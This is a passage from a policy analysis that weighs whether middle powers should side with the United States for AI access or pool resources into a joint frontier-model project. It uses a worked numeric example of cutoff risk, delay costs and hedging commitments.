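The result depends heavily on the project's chance of success. If the risk of a cutoff is 25%, siding early is worth 65. To match that, pooling would need a 17% chance of success if the blocs were certain to stay open, 55% if they had an even chance of closing, and 69% if they were certain to close. No group of countries has ever tried such a project, so nobody knows its real chance of success.

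The example also treats a cutoff and the closing of the blocs as unrelated, though they are probably related. An American government that closed its bloc might value the countries inside more and treat them better, which would make siding early safer than the example suggests. But the fear of leaks that led it to close the bloc might also lead it to withhold its newest models from allies, which would make siding early riskier.

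A value of 10 may be too low for late entry into closed blocs. The country could keep using any open-weight models it had saved, and rivals sometimes compete for latecomers. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union helped pay for it instead. If such competition raised the value of late entry to 40, pooling would be worth 50 even with closed blocs, and it would be better than siding early if the risk of a cutoff exceeded 50%. But a power that guarded AI as a weapon would worry that a newcomer might pass it on to the other side, a risk that did not arise with the dam.

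A coalition could also improve its odds by recognising failure early. If the blocs have an even chance of closing within four years, and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is about 16%. If a coalition could tell after one year whether its project would fail, pooling would be worth about 60 instead of 46, because the blocs would probably still be open. This supports the planned shutdown that Tan and colleagues want if their Airbus-style company misses its targets. It also shows a drawback of Leicht's plan to make members commit most of their resources irrevocably, which would stop them from leaving under American pressure but would also keep them in a failing project while the blocs closed.

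### What delay costs

Leicht priced the project at $500 billion in June 2026 and estimates that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion. If he is right, it now costs about $600 billion. If middle powers spent the next two years bargaining with Washington before building anything, the order Ward-Jackson proposes, it would cost about $1 trillion at the end of 2028.

Money is only part of the problem. Leicht told Reed that the American labs keep their best coding agents for themselves, and that the further behind a new project's agents are when it starts, the harder it is to catch up with those labs.

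In February 2025 the EU hoped to raise €20 billion for AI gigafactories, but the July 2026 tender included at most €10 billion of public money. Brookings complains that the EU's commitment has shrunk while American spending has grown.

The current joint and national projects would also finish late if some forecasts of AI progress are right. The EU's first gigafactories and the first model from Japan's Noetra are due around 2028. Leicht thinks a moonshot might produce a frontier model about two years after launch, which would be around the end of 2028 if it launched today. Its four-year budget would run until the end of 2030. But in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Digg reported that in November Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg uses the term for AI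 that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

Both forecasts come from people at companies that build AI, and both could be wrong. Even with an automated researcher, the great powers would not immediately close their blocs. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, a country that gets good AI in 2030 may still have plenty of time to benefit from it.

Siding takes time as well. A country that signs a compute-for-access deal has little more than a promise until the data centre is built. But it can sign while its chips, energy and market still matter to Washington, whereas a country that tries building first won't bargain until it knows whether its project works. Waiting does have an advantage, because by 2028 governments should know much more about whether the lag is growing and whether Washington has repeated the June suspension. Waiting for that information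 is reasonable if the country spends the time becoming a more useful partner rather than holding conferences on sovereignty.

### Doing both

Many middle powers are already trying to build jointly while siding with a great power. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026, opened its gigafactory tender five weeks later and helped to launch the EFAI research lab in December. Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica and fund their own models. Washington has not obviously punished any of them for doing both. But these projects are too small to threaten American companies, so this is weak evidence about how Washington would treat one that could.

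Brookings recommends working within Pax Silica on supply chains and protection against Chinese pressure, and alongside it on models, data and purchasing. It warns that if middle powers dropped every independent project for fear of seeming anti-American, they would be left to accept priorities set in Washington. Leicht is less comfortable with strategies that stop short of a frontier model. He told Reed that each is a bet on something going right, such as followers keeping up or local industry earning much of the revenue. Even so, he thought a country could make enough of these bets to "probably end up fine".

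In the worked example, suppose a country sides with the United States and also pays 5 for its share of a modest pooled backup. Its AI is worth 75 while access lasts and, say, 45 after a cutoff. This combination beats siding with the United States without a backup once the risk of a cutoff passes about 17%. With an even chance of closed blocs, it also beats the frontier project unless a cutoff is almost certain.

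The calculation assumes that Washington tolerates the backup and that the coalition tolerates American deals. Some commitments would make one of these impossible, or at least much harder.

| Commitment | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Letting an American company decide which models a data centre may run | Pooling, because the coalition could not use those chips |
| Promising most spare electricity to an American data centre | Pooling, until the country builds more power plants |
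| Accepting an American ban on "duplicative initiatives" | Pooling of almost any kind |
| Forbidding coalition members to sign American deals | Siding, unless the country leaves the coalition |
| Threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or memory | Siding, because Washington would doubt the country's reliability |
| Hiring engineers for their former employers' secrets | Siding, because American labs would not trust the country with more |

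Electricity is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Leicht's moonshot would need 5–6 gigawatts, and a government that has promised its spare capacity to OpenAI for 15 years may discover only later that it has none left to offer a coalition. Ending such a contract would also damage the trust the country needs as a customer.

Other investments help with both paths. Leicht's conditions for joining a guarded bloc include secure data centres and protection against model theft, and a coalition with a valuable model would need both too. Engineers who learn to test American models can also test a joint one. A data centre that a country builds for an American company could later run a coalition's model, provided the country or a local company owns the chips and the contract allows it.
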